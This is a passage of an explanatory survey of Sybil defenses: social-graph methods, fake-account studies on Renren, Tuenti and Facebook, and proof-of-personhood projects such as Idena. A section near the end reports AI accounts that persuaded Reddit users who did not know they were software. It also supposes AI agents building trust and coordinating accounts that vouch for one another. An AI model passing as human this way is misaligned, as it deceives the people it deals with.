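The sum measures how far the actual probabilities are from perfectly even ones. It is 0 if the two are identical and approaches 1 if they have almost nothing in common. Δ is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. SybilLimit, the successor to SybilGuard, sets it at around 1/n, where n is the number of honest users. A graph is fast mixing if t grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* suggests 20 or 30 steps for a million users.

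Low conductance makes mixing slow, because a walk that starts inside an isolated group takes a long time to leave it. If the honest region mixes quickly, a walk from Alice can reach any part of it in t steps but will probably not cross an attack edge. If there are n honest users and a walk starts from a random one, it has at most a 1/n chance of crossing a particular attack edge at a particular step. With g attack edges, the chance of crossing any of them within t steps is therefore at most gt/n. For a million honest users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is at most 2%.

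### How SybilLimit decides whom to accept

SybilGuard gave each user long walks, of about 2,000 steps in a network of a million, and Alice accepted Joe if enough of their walks met. This let in nearly 2,000 Sybil identities per attack edge. Above roughly 15,000 attack edges, the method could no longer limit them at all, because such long walks were too likely to stray into the Sybil region. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced the long walks in 2008 with many short ones:

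1. Alice's software starts about √m random walks of t steps each and records the last friendship that each one crosses.
2. Joe's software does the same. It also registers his public key with the person at the end of each walk.
3. Joe sends Alice his list of final friendships. If one of them is also on her list, her software checks with the person at the end of that link that Joe's key is registered there.
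4. Each final friendship on Alice's list has a quota of people it can admit. If the one she shares with Joe still has room, she accepts him. If they share several, her software uses the one that has admitted the fewest people.

It may seem unlikely that two short lists would overlap. If a million users have 20 friends each, there are 10 million friendships, and √m is about 3,162. Each of Joe's walks has only a 1 in 3,162 chance of ending on a friendship from Alice's list. But he has 3,162 walks, and the chance that they all miss is

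(1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

so the lists overlap 63% of the time. This is the birthday paradox, by which two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. If Alice and Joe both double their number of walks, the chance of an overlap rises to 98%. SybilLimit also requires the two walks to have crossed the friendship in the same direction, so it needs somewhat more. Yu and colleagues used 10,000 walks per user in a simulated network with a million users and 10.9 million friendships.

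The lists contain friendships rather than people because random walks visit popular people more often, whereas they end on every friendship equally often.

Mallory can try to get Sybil identities accepted by sending walks across the attack edges into the honest region. To limit this, each honest user's software decides in advance which friend a walk goes to next, based on which friend it came from. Walks that arrive from different friends leave toward different friends, and walks that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path afterward. Mallory's walks through one attack edge therefore share a path and differ only in how many steps they have left when they enter. They can end in at most t places, and each place accepts only one key.

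All users repeat this about √m times with fresh random choices, so Mallory gets at most g × t × √m registrations. Each registration has about a √m/m chance of being on Alice's list. Multiplying the two gives at most about g × t matches, or t per attack edge.

Mallory can also exploit any of Alice's own walks that cross an attack edge. Mallory controls where such a walk ends and could use it to claim a match for an unlimited number of Sybil identities, so SybilLimit sets a quota on how many people each walk can admit. If 2% of Alice's 3,162 walks cross an attack edge, Mallory controls about 63 of them. If a million honest users were spread evenly over Alice's walks, each walk would need to admit about 316 people. With that quota, Mallory's 63 walks can admit about 20,000 Sybil identities, which is again gt. Honest users aren't spread evenly in practice, so the quotas have to be somewhat looser.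 Alice doesn't know the size of the network either, so her software raises the quota as the average number of people admitted per walk rises. In the simulations, the quota was at least four times that average.

She also doesn't know m, so her software has to work out how many walks to make. It starts with one and keeps doubling until she accepts about 95% of a test group. The software picks this group using short random walks, few of which cross an attack edge, so nearly all the members are honest.

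### What SybilLimit guarantees

SybilLimit assumes that the honest region has a mixing time of at most t and that the number of attack edges is far smaller than n/t. If both hold, then with high probability nearly every honest user accepts nearly all the other honest users and, for each attack edge, at most a constant times t Sybil identities. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the Sybil region.

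Yu reports that in simulations on networks of about 100,000 to a million honest users, SybilLimit accepted about 95% of honest users and 10 to 20 Sybil identities per attack edge. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attack edges in a network of a million gets 10,000 to 20,000 Sybil identities accepted. That many would be tolerable in a file-storage network but could easily decide a close vote.

With 50,000 attack edges and walks of 20 steps, gt/n reaches 1, so the formula no longer gives a useful limit on the chance of a walk leaving the honest region. But the formula overestimates the risk, and the defense can still work past this point. In a SybilGuard simulation with 2,500 attack edges and routes of 1,906 steps, gt/n was almost 5, yet most routes still stayed in the honest region for 99.8% of users. In a simulated network of a million users, SybilLimit continued to admit about ten Sybil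 identities per attack edge until there were nearly 100,000 attack edges, by which point it was accepting as many Sybil identities as there were honest users.

The guarantee doesn't cover everyone. If nine of Alice's ten friends are Sybil identities, most of her walks will lead to a Sybil identity at the first step. The guarantee also depends on the mixing assumption. If mixing takes twice as long, Alice must either double the length of her walks and accept twice as many Sybil identities, or keep them short and reject more honest people. Walks of 10 to 15 steps were enough in the three simulated networks that came from real data, but the researchers had first removed everyone with fewer than five links, which makes a network mix faster.

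No method based on mixing time alone can keep out every Sybil identity. Mallory could attach a small cluster of Sybils, say three, to each attack edge. These clusters would barely slow the mixing, so they would look like honest people with few friends. SybilLimit is therefore within a factor of about log n of the best possible result for a fast-mixing network.

### Advogato and SumUp: limiting the flow of trust

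The idea of limiting how many fake identities each fooled person can let in is older than SybilGuard. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, applied it to deciding which PGP keys to trust. Levien then built Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Its members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used these certifications to decide who could post.

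Levien (2004) explains in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* why Advogato evaluated all its members together. If a system judges each account separately, as PGP does with keys, whatever trick gets one false account accepted will work for any number of them. Advogato treated trust as a limited supply that flowed from a few chosen accounts, called the seed, along members' certifications of each other. Each member had a capacity, which was smaller for members further from the seed. A member with a capacity of nine used one unit to be accepted and could pass on the other eight. If an attacker fooled that member, at most eight of the attacker's accounts could get in through them. The total number of false accounts accepted is at most the sum of the fooled members' capacities, minus one for each fooled member.

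*The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* disputes this. If attackers can also choose which honest members the fooled members certify, they can move more fooled members close to the seed, where capacities are large. The number of false accounts could then grow with the square of the attackers' effort. Matt Brubeck replied in the comments that Levien's proof holds if attackers can only persuade fooled members to certify false accounts. That assumption may be fair for members who have been deceived, but someone who steals a member's account can use it to certify anyone.

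Levien reported very little spam or trolling on Advogato, which had more than 1,000 active members, but called this anecdotal evidence.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a system that uses a similar flow to count votes. Each vote must follow a path through the friendship graph to the person collecting the votes, and most links can carry only one vote. With high probability, the number of bogus votes is no more than the number of attack edges. An attacker with 1,000 attack edges would get about 1,000 votes, compared with 10,000 or more under SybilLimit. But SumUp needs a map of the whole network, and it works only when a small share of the honest users vote, because if everyone voted at once, the limited links would block honest votes too.

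### SybilInfer and SybilRank: using the whole graph

SybilLimit lets each user decide whether to accept another account while seeing only their own friends in the network. SybilInfer and SybilRank use the whole graph, which a company that runs a social network already has.

SybilInfer looks for a group of people whose random walks mostly end within the group, with the endpoints spread evenly among its members. It adjusts the walks so that they don't end more often at people with more friends, and it labels everyone outside the group as Sybil. On a synthetic network of 1,000 users, Sybils made up a smaller share of the identities SybilInfer accepted than of those SybilLimit accepted. But its designers did not prove a limit on its errors, and Yu points out that experiments alone can miss the worst attack.

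SybilRank doesn't label accounts as honest or Sybil. It ranks them by suspicion so that a company's staff know which to check first. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe how it works. The company divides a fixed amount of trust among accounts that its staff have checked. In each round, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends, so the trust of account v after round i is

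Tᵢ(v) = the sum of Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u) over all friends u of v

where deg(u) is the number of friends u has. This gives the exact probabilities of where a random walk would be after i steps, without running any walks. The process stops after a number of rounds proportional to log n. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, since popular accounts collect more, and puts the accounts with the lowest results at the bottom of the list.

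Cao and colleagues give an example with five honest accounts, four Sybil identities and one attack edge. Two of the honest accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the honest accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend, while the Sybil identities have between 5 and 18. After more than 50 rounds, so much trust has leaked across the attack edge that all nine accounts have 27 units per friend, and the ranking no longer separates honest accounts from Sybil identities. The process therefore has to stop after trust has spread through the honest region but before much of it reaches the Sybil identities.

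If the honest region is fast mixing and the attack edges are placed at random, at most O(log n) Sybil identities per attack edge rank above honest users. This roughly matches SybilLimit's guarantee, with much less computation. Starting from more trusted accounts doesn't slow the calculation, so a company can choose them from many separate communities. Without a trusted account of its own, a community with few links to the rest of the network might receive so little trust that its honest members look like Sybil identities.

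### Why every method needs a trusted starting point

A narrow connection between two regions doesn't show which one is honest. Mallory could copy the entire honest network, and the two halves would look identical. Traupman cites a proof that this problem affects every symmetric reputation system, meaning one whose scores depend only on the pattern of links. In such a system, each copy would have the same score as the person it imitates.

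In SybilLimit, Alice starts from herself. She knows she is honest, so her side of the narrow connection is the honest one. Mallory can run the same software from a Sybil identity, but the results won't affect anyone else. PGP also starts from the user's own key. The drawback is that Alice and Blake may disagree about whether Joe is real. This hardly matters if they are choosing whose computers will store their files, but a poll needs a single answer about who can vote.

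A system that gives everyone the same answer needs someone to choose its starting point. Advogato's was written into the site's software, which Levien said had caused no problems in practice but was still a concern. SybilRank depends on the company's staff to choose honest accounts to start from. One wrong choice does limited damage because each starting account receives only a small part of the trust. These systems therefore still need a little of the central authority that Douceur considered necessary, but it has to check only a few accounts.

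## Why did graph defenses fail on real social networks?

SybilLimit's guarantee holds only if attackers have few attack edges and the honest region mixes quickly. The SybilLimit paper tested the defense on real friendship graphs but had to simulate the attackers. Between 2010 and 2013, other researchers measured how fast real networks mix and how real attackers behave, and their results cast doubt on both assumptions.

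### Spammers with 155 friends each

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied about 660,000 accounts that Renren had banned. Renren was then China's largest social network, with 120 million users and features similar to Facebook's. Spammers used fake accounts there to spread advertisements.

Most of these accounts had no link to any other Sybil identity, although in theory they should have linked mostly to one another. Yang and colleagues give the share with no such link as over 70% in one place and 80% in another. Their other figures imply that it was about 86%, since they put the largest cluster at about 65,000 accounts and 69% of all those with such a link.

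The spammers targeted ordinary users instead. In a sample of 1,000 Sybil accounts that volunteers had checked by hand, 77% claimed to be women, compared with 47% of all Renren users, and many had attractive photographs. The spammers used commercial programs, one of which cost $37, to find users with many friends, who are more likely to accept requests from strangers. Recipients accepted 26% of friend requests from Sybil accounts and 79% of those from normal users. Most people could therefore spot a fake, but an account that sends 600 requests at that rate still gets 156 friends.

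The largest cluster contained 63,541 accounts. They had 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges, or about 155 attack edges per account. By the formula in the previous section, the cluster's conductance was

φ = 9,848,881 / (9,848,881 + 2 × 134,941) ≈ 0.97

Mallory's group in the earlier example had a conductance of 0.001, so a search for isolated groups would find it easily. The cluster on Renren would not stand out in such a search.

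SybilLimit also needs the number of attack edges to be far smaller than n/t. For 120 million users and walks of 20 steps, n/t is 6 million. This one cluster had more attack edges than that, though it contained less than a tenth of the banned accounts. At 20 Sybil identities per attack edge, the guarantee would allow about 197 million Sybils, more than the number of users on the site. SybilLimit can keep working somewhat beyond n/t, but in simulations it broke down at about one attack edge for every ten honest users, and this cluster alone had one for every twelve.

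Some people accepted friend requests from almost anyone. The second-largest cluster had only 631 accounts, but those accounts had over a million attack edges to just 21,014 people. On average, each of those people had befriended about 50 of the 631 accounts.

Renren's records showed when each friendship began, so Yang and colleagues could check whether spammers had built the largest cluster of Sybil accounts on purpose. To do that, a spammer would link the accounts to one another first, so that they looked established, and then send requests to strangers. But in 1,000 accounts from the cluster, links to other Sybils formed at almost random times in each account's life. Most of these links were probably accidental, because the spammers' software searched for popular users to befriend and sometimes found other Sybils that had gained many friends, and Sybils almost always accepted requests.

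The study could include only accounts that Renren had caught. Yang and colleagues had built a detector that caught about 100,000 of them by flagging accounts whose friends mostly didn't know one another. That detector would tend to miss close-knit groups of Sybil identities. Renren's earlier methods caught the other 560,000, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The bias also can't account for the attack edges, because any accounts that Renren missed could only have added more.

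### Worse than tossing a coin

In 2013, Alvisi and colleagues simulated the Renren attack on the Facebook network they had used to test conductance. They gave each Sybil identity many links to honest users, then measured how often each of five algorithms ranked a randomly chosen honest user as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen Sybil. A perfect algorithm would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

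| Algorithm | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Limits the flow of trust, like SumUp | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | Compares the ends of many short random walks | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | Compares long random walks | 0.44 |
| ACL | Uses random walks that keep returning to the user who starts them | 0.37 |
| Mislove's algorithm | Grows a group around the user, keeping its conductance low | 0.34 |

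All five did worse than random guessing, so they tended to rate Sybil identities as more trustworthy than honest users. This is probably because a Sybil identity with friends all over the network is only a few steps from anyone, while many honest people have a few friends in one corner of it.

Alvisi and colleagues recommended ACL. Against the kind of attack that earlier researchers had imagined, it withstood about five times as many attack edges as SybilLimit. Even in that kind of attack, an attacker who arranged Sybil identities in a chain could get Mislove's algorithm to accept all of them with just two attack edges.

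### Real networks mix slowly

The assumption of fast mixing fails if honest people form separate communities. Suppose Alice and Joe live in distant towns, with many friendships within each town but only a few between the two. If Mallory has equally few attack edges into Alice's town, Alice's random walks will rarely reach either Joe's town or the Sybil region. Her software then can't distinguish the real people in Joe's town from Sybils.

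*Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, 2010) tested this assumption by calculating how many steps a walk needs to come within 0.1 of an even spread over a network's friendships. SybilLimit's designers had used walks of 10 to 15 steps. The distance from an even spread is the Δ in the previous section's formula, and 0.1 is much easier to reach than the 1/n that SybilLimit's theory requires. Even so, walks on the blogging network LiveJournal needed at least 1,500 to 2,500 steps. Walks on Facebook, YouTube and DBLP, a database of computer scientists and their co-authors, needed between 100 and about 400.

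With a million users (n) and a mixing time of 1,500 steps (t), n/t is about 667, so an attacker needs only a few hundred attack edges to threaten SybilLimit's guarantee.

Mixing time measures how long a random walk takes to mix from the worst starting point in a network, and walks from most people in these networks mixed faster. Mohaisen and colleagues found that walks from most starting points still usually needed more than 15 steps to mix.

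Removing everyone with fewer than five links, and repeating this until everyone left has at least five, can eliminate most of a network's members. Alvisi and colleagues applied this step, which SybilLimit's tests had used, to a network of Wikipedia editors. The network shrank by more than 85%, from 92,117 people to 13,069, and its estimated conductance rose from 0.047 to 0.333. The same step removed 79% of users from the review site Epinions, 73% from DBLP and 36% from the Facebook graph.

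Yu, who led the design of SybilGuard and SybilLimit, answered such criticism in 2011. He argued that removing these people works like a rule requiring new users to make at least five friends. Those with fewer could still use the system by adopting a trusted friend's judgments about everyone else, but other users would not recognize them as honest, so they couldn't store other people's files or vote. A backup network loses little without their disks. In the town's poll on closing its main street, however, newcomers and people with few friends would lose their vote.

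Yu also questioned whether a defense needs the whole network to mix quickly. Many networks mix slowly because small groups of around 100 people are each attached by a single link to a large core. Random walks might need to mix well only in the core, which can hold about half the users. The mathematical argument might then hold, but a test of personhood that recognizes only half the population isn't much use.

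### Are online friends close enough?

Yu's strongest reply was that the trust in networks like Facebook is too weak for SybilLimit, which counts only friends who have exchanged a secret key. Facebook friends may never have met. Yu published his article a few months after the Renren study and didn't discuss it, but the same answer applies, because Renren's spammers got their 9.8 million attack edges in a network where forming a friendship took one click.

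This is a fair defense of the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that break its assumptions, but a defense still needs a network that satisfies them. Mohaisen and colleagues found that networks based on real acquaintance tended to mix more slowly than those in which strangers link freely. Some networks of physicists who had written papers together needed 200 to 400 steps to mix, though they had only about 4,000 to 11,000 members. The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. A network with trustworthy links is likely to be divided into communities, which slows mixing, and a network that mixes quickly may do so because its links are easy to form.

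Somebody also has to build the network. Exchanging keys with friends is easier than PGP's keysigning because nobody has to check passports or key fingerprints, but it would probably put newcomers off for the same reason keysigning did.

Yu suggested inferring trust from what people already do online, which would spare them this work. Two Facebook friends who video chat, or who often write to each other about private matters, probably know each other well. But only the company that carries those conversations could infer this.

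### What worked at Tuenti and Facebook

Graph methods did catch fake accounts when companies ran them. Tuenti, the largest social network in Spain with about 11 million users, employed 14 people to inspect accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of those accounts were fake. In 2011, Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the whole network, and about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts warranted suspension.

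For this estimate, staff inspected 100 randomly chosen accounts from each block of 50,000. In the lowest block, all 100 were fake. Checking all 200,000 accounts would take about 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

SybilRank did better at Tuenti than the Renren study would suggest, mainly because nobody could join Tuenti without an invitation. Every fake account was therefore linked to whoever had invited it, and many fakes formed the clusters that the theory predicts. Cao and colleagues also helped SybilRank by removing links from accounts with extremely large numbers of friends and leaving out very new users, who have too few friends to judge. They also had staff look for honest starting accounts in each of the 595 communities they found.

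Above the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what proportion SybilRank missed.

*Íntegro*, by Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, reports a February 2014 test of a rival method at Tuenti, and describes the site as open to everyone by then. In that test, only 43% of the 20,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the later one covered only people who were active on a particular day. But some of the fakes that SybilRank now ranked higher had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254.

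Íntegro tries to predict which real users will accept a fake's friend request. It gives their friendships less weight, so that less trust flows through them to the fakes. Attackers can rewrite their own profiles, but they don't control how their victims behave. The predictions were only moderately good, picking out the victim from a pair of one victim and one other user 76% of the time. That was enough to raise the share of fakes among the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts to 95%.

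Facebook's SybilEdge, presented in *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020), is designed to detect fake accounts before they have made many friends, when they are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 friend requests. Facebook disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them within minutes of their creation, but the fakes that remained still made up about 5% of its monthly users.

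SybilEdge uses the fact that fakes and real people tend to approach different users. If a new account sends requests to a set of people, the odds that it is fake become

odds = π / (1 − π) × the product of r_fake / r_real over everyone it approaches

where π is the share of new accounts that are fake, and r_fake and r_real are the chances that a fake or a real user would choose that person. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and one of them approaches three people whom fakes choose three times as often as real users do. The odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%. If all three refuse, and each is twice as likely to refuse a fake as a real user, the probability rises to 92%.

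On Facebook, SybilEdge, by Breuer and colleagues, scored above 0.9 on the scale that Alvisi and colleagues used, where their five algorithms scored between 0.34 and 0.49. But SybilEdge had far more data, because Facebook had already judged most active accounts to be real or fake and had records of who sent friend requests to whom and who refused them.

Tuenti and Facebook could see the whole graph, but Íntegro and SybilEdge also relied on users' behavior. Behavior alone can work well. At Renren, Yang and colleagues used a simple rule based on how often an account sent friend requests, how many were accepted, and whether its friends knew one another. In the hand-checked sample, the rule caught 98.7% of the Sybil accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal ones.

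SybilGuard's designers had hoped users could protect themselves without a central authority. In these successes, the authority was a company that watched everything its users did. It could stop much of the spam, but it couldn't promise that every remaining account belonged to a different person. A town that wanted to count votes would have to trust the company for the result.

### What AI does to the price of an attack edge

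Attack edges were cheap even before chatbots could hold a conversation. Boshmaf and colleagues reported that attackers could connect their fake accounts to 1,000 users for $26 or less, or at most 2.6 cents per user. At that price, the nearly 100,000 attack edges that defeated SybilLimit in a simulated network of a million users would cost about $2,600.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, argue that graphs are becoming more useful as generative AI improves. They point out that an AI can write a convincing profile and posts but can't force anyone to accept a friend request. However, people decide whether to accept partly by looking at the profile and posts, so an AI that writes more convincing ones will probably also get more requests accepted.

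AI accounts can earn a community's own marks of approval. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned more than 100 deltas from members who didn't know they were debating with software. But people go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, so the experiment can't show how many of them would have accepted a friend request.

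A higher acceptance rate would also weaken one of the best remaining defenses. Alvisi and colleagues proposed that companies flag any account whose friend requests mostly fail, which would push attackers back toward isolated clusters. Suppose strangers accept 10% of Mallory's requests, and the company flags accounts with a success rate below 50%. For every 100 requests to strangers, a Sybil account must send 80 to Mallory's other accounts, which always accept, so that 90 out of 180 succeed. That makes eight internal links for each attack edge (Alvisi and colleagues put it at seven). If strangers accept 26%, as on Renren, the account needs only 48 internal requests, or fewer than two per attack edge, and if they accept half, it needs none.

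AI may matter most for the strong friendships Yu wanted to rely on, because building them used to take human time. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of a single software project. An AI agent could pursue hundreds of such relationships at once and coordinate the accounts that vouch for one another. Yu's suggestion of treating regular written chats as evidence of trust looks especially weak now that chatbots can pass for people in text. Video chats are probably better evidence, since people are still fairly good at recognizing machines in speech.

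One later design doesn't need attack edges to be scarce. *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016; a different Yu) assumes that some honest users, scattered at random, will befriend anyone, while the rest always refuse Sybil identities. Real friendships tend to form among people who are close in some way, such as where they live or what they do. An account that befriends gullible people all over the network therefore has many friends who aren't close to one another. The method certifies only users in the well-connected core, and under its assumptions it never certifies a Sybil identity.

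Schonebeck and colleagues were responding to attacks like the one on Renren, where most people rejected the spammers' friend requests. Their guarantee depends on careful users continuing to refuse. An AI account that spent months getting to know one neighborhood, and talked convincingly about its schools and football team, might persuade some of them to accept. It still couldn't meet them, so counting only friendships made in person would keep attack edges hard to create, but it would also exclude people who know each other only online.

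## What happened when communities tried to certify one account per person?

Several communities have tried to guarantee one account per person, which Tuenti and Facebook couldn't do, without relying on a company or a state. Most asked people to prove to one another that they were real people by meeting, recording a video or solving puzzles. Idena, the most closely studied of these systems, admitted almost only real people, yet 23 operators came to control at least 40% of its accounts.

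### Everyone in one place at the same time

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, were concerned with users who get banned for spamming and simply open another account. They blamed disposable accounts rather than anonymity, so they wanted each person to have one lasting pseudonym that nobody could trace to a name. People would get theirs at a "pseudonym party", and the scheme relied on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once.

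Suppose the town that is polling residents about its main street holds such a party. Residents gather in the town hall before noon. At noon the organizers close the doors, and people leave one at a time through a single exit, where each receives one anonymous token. Nobody can go back in for a second token, or get one at the next town's party if its doors close at the same time. If 400 people attend, the organizers hand out 400 tokens without checking anyone's passport.

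The party meets Douceur's conditions of simultaneous tests and equal resources, because the resource is a person's body and everyone has exactly one. The organizers are the weak point, because they could keep extra tokens for people who never came. So in a later version of the scheme, the organizers film the party, and attendees may cover their faces to stay anonymous.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) objects that such parties would be illegal in much of the world, since most countries restrict public gatherings and masks. The mask objection seems weaker for a private hall, and attendees could go unmasked if they accepted being recognized. But a government that can refuse permission for the gathering can decide whether anyone gets a token. The parties also exclude anyone who is ill, at work or looking after a baby at noon that day. Pseudonym parties have mostly remained a research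 idea.

Encointer applies the same principle to local currencies and has run in small communities, including one in Zurich. Members meet regularly in small groups at places the software assigns, and all the groups meet at the same time. They confirm on their phones who came, and each attendee receives a small income in the community's currency. Random assignment stops Mallory from filling a group with accomplices. If Mallory holds a tenth of the registrations, Mallory's identities would be a majority in fewer than 1% of groups of five. But Mallory can still pay other people to attend.

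### Vouching by video

Other projects let people join from home. BrightID asks users to connect with people they know, in person or on a video call, and analyzes the resulting graph. One of its early methods was a variant of SybilRank, so it also needed trusted members to start from. Newcomers who knew nobody could meet a host on a group video call. That made joining easier, but a host who has met hundreds of strangers may not notice when one comes back under a second name.

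Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) reviewed BrightID and other systems in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* They argued that identity systems that rely on signed claims from trusted third parties leave open who checks those third parties. Community vouching is meant to fill that gap, but a link that takes one video call is not very hard to get.

Proof of Humanity gives members a financial reason to check one another. An applicant uploads a video of themselves and pays a deposit, and an existing member has to vouch for them. For several days, any member can challenge the applicant for not being a real person or for already having an account. An online court called Kleros decides the dispute. A successful challenger takes the deposit, and an applicant who is accepted gets it back. Members receive an income in tokens, and at first they had equal votes.

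Checking 10,000 members for duplicates means comparing about 50 million pairs of faces, so challengers realistically need face-recognition software. The deposit gives them a reason to use it, but neither helps if Mallory recruits people with different faces. One case before the court concerned a member accused of running "sock puppets", accounts that appear to belong to other people. AI-generated video also threatens any system in which members judge each other on screen.

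Honest members also give up some privacy, since they publish a video of their face next to an account whose payments anyone can see. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes an extension that lets members prove they are registered without showing which member they are. Proof of Humanity's governing body has since moved away from one vote per person.

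### How Idena counted people

Idena, launched in August 2019, is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. On most blockchains, influence goes to whoever owns the most computing power or money. Idena's founders wanted each person to have one account, one node, one vote and an equal share of the rewards.

Idena's members prove themselves at ceremonies held every one to three weeks. Members all over the world start at the same moment and have two minutes to solve six puzzles called flips. A flip shows four pictures in two orders, and only one order tells a story, such as mixing flour, frying the dough and serving pancakes. Members make the flips from random pairs of words, so there is always a fresh supply. A newcomer needs an invitation and reaches full "human" status after four ceremonies. Members with the intermediate status "verified" can already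 vote.

The puzzles test whether an account holder is human, and the time limit keeps one person from holding several accounts. According to Idena's *FAQ*, the limit is too short for one person to validate more than one. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotes that few people could manage two accounts and very few could manage three. An account's validated status also expires, so a second account has to pass again at every ceremony.

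The designers also anticipated account sales. Idena locks 20% of everything an account earns, and withdrawing this stake destroys the account. A seller who still knows the private key can therefore withdraw the stake right after the sale, which makes buying an account a bad idea.

According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, no bot managed to create an account on Idena between August 2019 and May 2022. Two of those colleagues, Nikulin and Berman, have an interest in that claim because both hold Idena's tokens and Nikulin founded it. The group's findings about Idena's human members are much less flattering.

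### How operators came to control real people's accounts

Idena had more than 6,000 accounts after 18 months. By then, groups of accounts were sending their earnings to a single address at the same time, and the money went on to exchanges and never came back. Somebody seemed to hold the private keys to all these accounts. Then modified versions of Idena's software turned up that hid the private key from the user. One of their makers had described a change as removing "dangerous buttons". In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency for attending ceremonies or recruiting others to attend.

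Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. Some participants never saw a private key, and others had one but didn't know what it was for. They were distinct humans who had solved the puzzles, as Idena required, but someone else owned the results.

Operators had a financial incentive because the rewards far exceeded local wages. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per ceremony, with a median of $14, for at most half an hour of work. The median wage was about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked. An operator who paid 500 Russian participants $1.09 each for half an hour would spend $545 per ceremony and, at the median reward, earn $7,000, of which $5,600 would not be locked. Operators probably had to pay more than that to get people to show up for so short a job, but they could easily afford to.

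Pool operators said they were providing a service, and the claim had some merit. An honest member had to keep a computer running, maintain a stable connection, update the software and sell tokens for local money, and could lose the account by missing ceremonies. Some participants returned to the pools even after learning what their accounts were worth.

Idena's developers first put watermarks on the puzzles to alert participants who were unknowingly working for an operator. Few participants seem to have realized what was happening, and the pools kept growing. In one apparent exception, an operator complained that somebody had stolen a balance, and the transactions suggested that a participant had found the key and emptied the account.

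In March 2021 the developers tried to get the pools to operate openly by allowing delegation, which let many accounts share one node. Members could hand over the tedious work without handing over their private keys. In exchange, each pool had only one vote.

Delegation also made pools more profitable. Take a pool of *a* accounts, each of which earns *c* for ceremonies and *m* for running the ledger. Let *t* be the cost of a participant's time and *n* the cost of a node. The operator's profit changed from

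a × (c + m − t − n)

to

a × (c + m − t) − n

so an operator with 500 accounts no longer had to pay for 499 of the nodes. The total reward was fixed, which meant that each new pooled account left less for everyone else. Members who ran their own accounts fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

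### How the researchers found the pools

A large pool might still have been a cooperative. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts and looked for signs that the operator had the members' private keys, which after delegation an operator no longer needed. They looked for these patterns:

- Many accounts joined the pool, or closed, at the same moment or one right after another.
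- Accounts sent the operator money they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them.
- The operator kept the rewards instead of passing them on, and often sent them to an exchange.
- When an account closed, its locked stake went to the operator.

All 31 pools showed signs of outside control, though two were less clear on some points. One of the two was a small Egyptian pool that returned money to some accounts. Its operator had posted images of children working on the puzzles.

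The researchers then traced payments between pools and found that the 31 pools belonged to 23 operators. In May 2022 these operators made up less than 0.6% of the network's independent participants but controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

These figures may be too low, because nobody analyzed the 84 pools with 15 to 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network. Their wallets held little money per account on average, much like those of the confirmed puppeteers, while family-sized pools held about thirteen times as much. This is weak evidence of puppeteering, because balances in family pools varied enormously and a few rich families could account for the difference.

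It is harder to show that the participants were being exploited. Giving someone else your private key could be a deliberate choice, like leaving money with a broker. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that a custody business of this size would have advertised and that at least a few of its customers would have complained, but they found no advertisements or complaints. The operators of about 14% of all accounts also said openly that they paid people to attend. Inferring exploitation from the lack of advertisements and complaints is reasonable, but it isn't proof. Whether the participants were exploited matters less for a vote than for the participants themselves, because whoever holds the key decides the vote either way.

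### Who had the votes?

Before delegation, an operator with the keys to 500 verified accounts ran 500 nodes and had 500 votes. A different person had solved the puzzles for each account, so a perfect test of humanity and uniqueness would have passed them all. Like a passport check at registration, such a test can't show who will use the account later or whether the person who solved the puzzles knows there is a vote.

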